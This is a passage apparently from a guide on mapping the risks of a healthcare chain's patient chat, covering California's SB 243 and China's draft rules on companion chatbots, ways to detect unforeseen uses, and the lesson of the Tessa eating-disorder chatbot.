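California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

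The law exempts bots used only for customer service and certain other business purposes. The refill page is clearly not a companion. The health chat is harder to classify, because some patients will use an open chat for company even if its operator didn't intend that. A memory feature or a warmer tone would make it look more like a companion, so the chain should ask a lawyer before adding either, and list both as changes that require a new mapping.

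The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in December 2025 for services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally. Under the draft, providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence and have a person take over when a user talks about suicide. The draft shows what Chinese regulators want, but operators have to follow the final text, which may set different limits. Both the Californian law and the Chinese draft count hours of continuous use, which is not a very meaningful measure for a form that people complete in two minutes.

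### Paperwork and unforeseen uses

A team under pressure can treat completing the map as the goal. It can fill in plausible numbers, name an owner and launch on the planned date, and the table will look the same as one that took months of work. The tables above would be easy to misuse this way, because "10 wrong notes a month" looks like a finding, but every number behind it is invented.

Open chat poses a more basic problem because nobody can list in advance what people will use it for. NIST acknowledges much of this, describing some risks of generative AI as unknown and therefore hard to scope, and others as known but hard to estimate because the range of users, inputs and outputs is so wide. A risk map of Argonne National Laboratory's chatbot drawn up before the launch could have included little about its purpose.

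Agreeing before the trial on which results would stop the launch partly solves the first problem. If no result could delay the launch, the mapping is only a formality. The chain could decide, for example, that the chat won't go live unless patients who use it seek urgent care at least as often as those who don't.

The map has to include a way of finding unforeseen uses. Each month, the chain could have staff read 500 conversations from patients who have agreed to this and count those that fit none of the listed uses. If 40 fit none, that is 8%, or about 8,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations. The clinical director can then add the new uses to the map, or restrict the chat if those uses are too risky. Argonne couldn't have done this because it stored no conversations.

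Apparently no study has compared harm in organisations that map their risks with harm in those that don't, so the case for mapping rests on reasoning and on individual failures. In the case of Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, a careful map of the scripted version would have been accurate in 2022 but misleading after the upgrade. A rule to redo the map whenever the software changed would have helped only if the supplier had announced the change, and the charity that offered the chatbot says it never did. But the charity could have sent the same twenty messages every week and compared the replies with the approved script. Any sentence that no expert had written would have been a reason to map the chatbot again.
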